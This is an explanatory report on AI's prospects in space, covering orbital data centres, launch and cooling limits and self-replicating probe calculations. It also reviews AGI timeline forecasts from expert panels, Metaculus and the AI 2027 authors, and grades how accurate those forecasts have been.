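AI already helps operate machines in space. NASA's Perseverance rover finds its own way around rocks on Mars because a radio signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach it. In December 2025, engineers used Claude to plan two of the rover's drives and checked the plans before sending them. Satellites in SpaceX's Starlink internet network detect close approaches and dodge other objects without waiting for an operator, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center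 Satellites* (2026). Like office agents, these systems operate equipment that people built, and people can replace the equipment in space only from Earth.

Getting equipment into orbit still costs $1,500 to $2,900 a kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Starship could reduce that considerably. SpaceX says the reusable version will carry more than 100 tonnes to low orbit, as Profile's *SpaceX не выполнила "двойной захват" ускорителя и корабля в 15-м пуске Starship* (2026) notes. Starship first reached a stable orbit on 28 September 2026, when it released 26 Starlink satellites, and it released another 26 on its next flight on 13 November.

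After that flight, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, more than 22 hours after lift-off, according to Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026). The booster developed a fault and exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. UA.News' *Starship launches 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit* reports that SpaceX had reused earlier Starship boosters but none of the current version. To make launch cheap, Starship will have to fly repeatedly with little repair, which SpaceX has not yet shown it can do.

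### Computers in orbit

The most advanced plans for AI in space are for orbital data centres. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites, called Starmind. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that a satellite in the right orbit can have sunlight almost all the time and collect eight times as much solar energy as the same equipment on the ground. Orbital data centres also have no neighbours to object to them, which matters more as opposition to data centres on Earth grows.

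Much smaller tests have begun. The start-up Starcloud ran an advanced Nvidia chip in orbit in late 2025. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, called it "a very minimal test" in an interview for WXXI News (*Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). The satellite can run a small AI model for only 15 minutes before it has to cool down. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 and test laser links between them. Its long-term design has clusters of 81 satellites, each cluster flying within a radius of one kilometre.

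Cooling is difficult because there is no air or water in space to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. The most a flat panel can radiate from its two sides is:

*P* = 2 × *A* × σ × *T*⁴

*P* is the power in watts, *A* is the area of one side in square metres, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes a Starmind satellite with up to 250 kilowatts of electrical power and 110 square metres of double-sided radiators. At 60°C, those radiators could shed at most about 150 kilowatts. To shed all 250, they would have to be at about 100°C, hotter than most data-centre operators let their chips get. The satellites may therefore have to run below peak power or carry larger radiators, which would make them heavier and more expensive to launch.

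The number of launches is a bigger obstacle. People have launched only about 28,000 satellites in all of history. To keep its licence, SpaceX must have its first Starmind satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX hopes to launch the first in 2027.

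Starship can carry at most 60 of the latest Starlink satellites, and Starmind's satellites have a slightly larger span. At 60 a flight, a million satellites would take nearly 17,000 flights. Analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Logs Thirteenth Starship Launch, First Starlink V3 Test* (2026) expect Starship to make 50 to 60 flights a year late in this decade. At 60 flights a year, deployment would take about 280 years. If the satellites lasted five years, as SpaceX expects of its new Starlink satellites, just replacing them would take nine flights a day. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* reports that Amazon, which runs a rival satellite network, told regulators that deployment could take centuries. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but its estimate follows from the expected flight rate. To deploy the satellites sooner, SpaceX would have to fly Starship far more often than the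 analysts expect.

Google is more cautious about timing. It thinks orbital data centres could make economic sense around 2035 if launch costs fall by roughly 90 percent, to about $200 a kilogram, or $20 million for a 100-tonne Starship load.

Even if all these plans succeeded, they would not amount to settling space. Every chip, solar panel and radiator would come from Earth, and no one would live or manufacture anything in orbit. If launches stopped, a data centre with a five-year life could not be replaced when it wore out, whereas self-sustaining industry would carry on. Orbital data centres could still help create such industry by funding cheaper rockets and research on cooling and repair.

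Launching everything from Earth could not produce the industry that AI 2027 describes. Sixty Starship flights a year could lift about 6,000 tonnes, and at that rate a trillion tonnes would take more than 160 million years. The material would have to come from space. If industry there began by processing 6,000 tonnes a year and doubled that amount every year, it would reach a trillion tonnes a year in about 27 years.

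### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the best-known calculation of how far this could go, in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, because the easier it is, the stranger it is that we see no sign of aliens having done it. They considered self-replicating probes, which would land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of themselves from the material there and launch the copies onward.

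"Eternity in Six Hours" makes two broad assumptions: that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control, and that any task people can perform can be automated. Because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, the paper suggests that a 30-gram machine could rebuild an industry. Its upper limit for the machine's weight is 500 tonnes, taken from a 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself.

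The probes need an enormous amount of energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose to get by dismantling Mercury and turning half of it into mirrors around the Sun. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the captured energy is used to launch material into space, where machines take five years to turn it into new collectors. These power more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the planet is removed in the last four.

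Mirrors covering a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit would have an area of about 42 quadrillion square kilometres. Growing to that size from one square kilometre takes about 55 doublings, so the plan requires one doubling every seven months for three decades. If each doubling took a year, as in Davidson and Hadshar's faster estimate for early robot factories, the job would take 55 years. If each took six years, as the last doubling of the world's robots did, it would take 330 years. Both times are short in the history of a civilisation, so the slower rates weaken the argument about aliens only slightly, though they weaken a forecast for 2035 much more.

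The six hours in the title come from a version with fusion rockets. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it the rocket and fuel needed to slow a 30-gram replicator from 80 percent of the speed of light. Sending two probes to each of 762 million reachable galaxies requires about 1.5 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. If the mirrors convert a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, collecting enough energy takes six hours. With 500-tonne replicators, it takes 11,400 years.

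Armstrong and Sandberg make a good case that known physics allows all this, but they give no date. They think people could plausibly have self-replicating machines and the necessary AI within "the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only once those machines work. People who expect superintelligence soon assume it would shorten the wait from millennia to years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that hardly anyone has tested that assumption. Researchers have put much more work into how capable AI might become than into how difficult particular technologies are to build. Epoch quotes Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably have spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Even a very large number of AI researchers might still have to wait for experiments, materials and factories.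 Epoch also regards fruit flies and other biological examples as weak evidence, because they show that something physical can double in days but not that a robot factory can.

Epoch proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. Binder's solar power system is the only public example Epoch could find. Such work can be useful. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch admits that it chose successful predictions and that including failed ones might make the record look much worse. Its proposal would at least give engineers specific numbers to dispute instead of a general belief in superintelligence.

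### Why early claims could matter

If industry in space grew quickly, whoever started first might gain a permanent advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful largely because of that land. A country or company with a short lead in AI could similarly take the best asteroids and places to collect sunlight. It might then dominate everyone else without attacking them or making them poorer.

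The advantage of starting first depends on how industry grows. If two countries double their industry in space every year and one starts two years earlier, its industry will always be four times as large as the other's. If each doubling takes less time than the last, that ratio grows. But the later country can still expand as long as unclaimed material remains, so a lead becomes permanent only if the first country occupies most of what is worth having or keeps others out by force. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, which would allow the first settlers to keep them indefinitely.

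They want countries to agree on rules before anyone has a large lead, partly because other governments are more likely to resist a seizure while they still can if it is clearly illegal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns material mined there.

Starmind's licence is an early example of the same issue in Earth orbit, because one country's regulator has authorised a single company, SpaceX, to put up about 35 times as many satellites as people have ever launched. The deadlines limit how long SpaceX can hold that permission without using it, but they also give the company a reason to fill those orbits quickly.

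## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

In late 2026, forecasters' central dates for AI that could replace people at their work ranged from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread comes from differences among the forecasters, and much of it from differences in what they were asked to predict. Few forecasts can be checked yet. Among those that can, expert panels mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while several famous individuals overestimated it.

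### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when AI experts and superforecasters expect AGI. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It released the results of its newest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

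Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. The dates below come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026. The AI Futures Project publishes its own staff's forecasts, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Source and date | Respondents | What has to happen | Condition | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts | A commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that this has happened | 2050 |
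| Same | Superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 users | One system passes four tests, including a typed conversation and a mathematics exam | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 users | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
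| Same | Same survey | Machines could do every occupation | Same | 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Six authors | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Same | Same | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Same | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The Institute's dates assume that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The median date on that assumption is 2050. Someone who held both views would therefore give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance only by the late 2050s.

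In 2016, the median forecast among researchers in the AI Impacts survey was that machines would outperform people at every task in 45 years. By 2024, the median was 18 years. Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Metaculus users have shortened their forecasts even more. In 2020, they thought AGI was about 50 years off, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

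Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier within three months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November all six thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. In August even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

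Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027, after they discard every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. Few simulations came close to matching it, so that date is based on an unusual sample from a model whose predictions had just been far off. They say they couldn't determine why, and that they published quickly and may have made errors. The six also share data and a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasters.

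### How much depends on the definition?

The Institute also asked its panel when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. The median forecast was 2030 for those tasks and 2050 for AGI. The same panel gave both answers in the same few weeks, so most of the 20-year gap must come from the difference between passing a set of tests and outperforming professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

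The forecast dates for Metaculus's easier question and the Institute's AGI question are 22 years apart, although here the respondents differ as well as the questions. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass for a person in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well in school-leavers' mathematics and learn an old video game. A system could do all of this and still be unable to run an insurer's claims department.

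The 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is stranger, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, yet the surveyed researchers put that much later. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear. Sarma and colleagues note that framing a question differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also find that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would not settle the disagreement.

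Some forecasters predict AGI without defining it. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich has left himself no way to grade this one.

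In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander estimates separately when AI will be able to do knowledge work and when it will actually do it. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50 percent chance that it will do half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. Adding the two medians puts the second milestone in the mid-2040s, though he sees a one-in-four chance that it comes less than three years after the first.

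### What do economists expect?

Economists expect much better AI by 2030 but a fairly ordinary economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, compares forecasts from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff helped write the paper. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with the usual medium-term forecast of 2 percent. After four years, the economy would be about 2 percent larger than at the usual rate, which is close to the modest scenario Korinek and colleagues modelled.

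They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall slightly, by about as much as population ageing would explain. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the paper's longer forecasts, in which the share falls from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.2 percent by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 55 percent if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress therefore adds about four percentage points to a decline that respondents expected anyway. Forecasts for the rapid case ranged from 45.5 to 61 percent, even excluding the highest and lowest tenths. Most economists expected employment of general clerks and customer service clerks to fall by 2030.

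In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. In the Institute's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even with 20 years for such AI to spread, the median forecast was only a sixth of the growth rate that Davidson calls explosive. The experts may believe that bottlenecks and politics will hold the economy back, or they may not have worked through what such AI would imply.

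No published survey appears to give experts' probabilities for AI planning an economy or for AI-run industry settling space. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democracies turning authoritarian, but neither of these outcomes. The nearest substitute is a question about AI's overall importance by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24 percent with agriculture, and 11 percent with the rise of humans. If they would put space settlement by machines in the top category, 11 percent is roughly the highest chance they would give it of happening by 2040.

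AI 2027 tells a story in which people start to colonise space around 2030, but it doesn't give that event a separate probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the whole scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning he thought there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. Four were about AI's scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the medal result a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across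 the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, but that figure assumes the results were independent. The same advances in language models produced all four, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

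The Institute's newer panel made a similar mistake. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent almost immediately, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But there were only 15 hard problems, so the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

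The median expert in a spring 2026 survey expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd collected more cases of forecasters underestimating AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd has an interest in showing that sceptics were wrong, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he counts his own forecasts among the failures, including the 7 percent chance he gave such a result by the end of 2027.

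Forecasts of AI revenue and of AI use at work were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising in 2026. A hospital that had followed his advice would have been short of radiologists a decade later. Hinton had drawn a conclusion about a whole profession from one task, reading images.

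By September 2026 the site had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately picks the most publicized predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd views company heads' forecasts more favorably, and thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

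The AI 2027 team has graded its own forecast several times. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario, and it moved its date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In the scenario, published in April 2025, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At two-thirds of that pace, it would arrive after 48 months, in spring 2029.

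By August the team put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In November it calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The scenario also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

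These grades are for a single storyline. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI but that their median dates were later, so a quiet 2027 would not by itself prove their probabilities wrong. The size of their revisions is more worrying. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his own median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence, but anyone planning around these dates would have had to redo their plans about twice a year.

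In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. American unemployment was still low in June 2026, just after the early end of that range, but the forecast runs until May 2030. Because he said this "could" happen, the forecast will be hard to prove wrong even then.

According to Lichtenberg, Amodei's position has shifted since. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was milder, saying that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he warned that the technology might, by its nature, cause lasting job losses, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. He described different outcomes in May and June, and has not given a new number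 or date to show which he thinks is more likely.

### Do the errors follow a pattern?

The common view that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effect on society is only partly right. Forecasters did underestimate AI's progress in mathematics, and Hinton did overestimate its effect on society. But AI 2027 and Musk both expected capabilities too early, and revenue and use at work grew faster than the panels expected. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on growth or employment by now.

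The record fits a different division slightly better, with panels predicting progress that was too slow and prominent individuals predicting progress that was too fast. Selection could partly explain this, because a panel's median leaves out its boldest members, while individuals usually become famous for bold forecasts.

Both patterns rest on very few cases. Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only Hinton's and Altman's are mainly about people's jobs. The many benchmark results mostly reflect the same acceleration after 2024, which Todd says he and others weren't sure would last. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, both of which need expensive equipment and paying customers. Robot factories would need those too, so forecasts about them may also be too optimistic, but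 two climate technologies are weak evidence for that.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that continued the existing trend. This favours extrapolation for measures like time horizons, which have several years of data. Extrapolation can't help with AI-run planning or industry in space, which have no trend to extend. Forecasters' accuracy on the early questions did not correlate with their views of the long-term risks, so a good short-term record is not yet a reason to trust someone's forecast for 2050.

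### What would change forecasters' minds?

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In METR's newest tests, the best models succeed only half the time on tasks that would take a person about a working week. Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. If that share kept rising by five points a month, it would pass half in early 2027, although Anthropic's definition of leading may not match what Sarma and colleagues mean by substantially automating research.

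The next measurement of how much AI speeds up research could substantially change the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Their model gives later dates when they assume that the speedup was already 1.2-fold in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7 by November. If the speedup were still about 1.7 in mid-2027, a superhuman AI researcher that year would look much less likely. Their forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so an industry-wide pause would leave it untested.

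Alexander says he would expect later dates if AI could not learn continuously from experience, if computing power ran short around 2028, or if progress stalled near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. Evidence that recursive self-improvement was strong would move him towards earlier dates, but he calls its strength one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Anthropic's economists say the next year or two could reveal which of their three scenarios is unfolding. McCrory's July 2026 forecast is easier to check. He predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. It would count against his forecast if, by July 2027, unemployment had risen markedly more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among everyone else. He accepts that AI capable of automating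 innovation could lead to a far more dramatic outcome, but doesn't expect it as soon as Amodei does.

The economists also warn that other shocks could hide the early signals. A recession in 2027 could raise unemployment among office workers for reasons unrelated to AI, and a boom in building data centres could keep total employment high even as offices stopped hiring.
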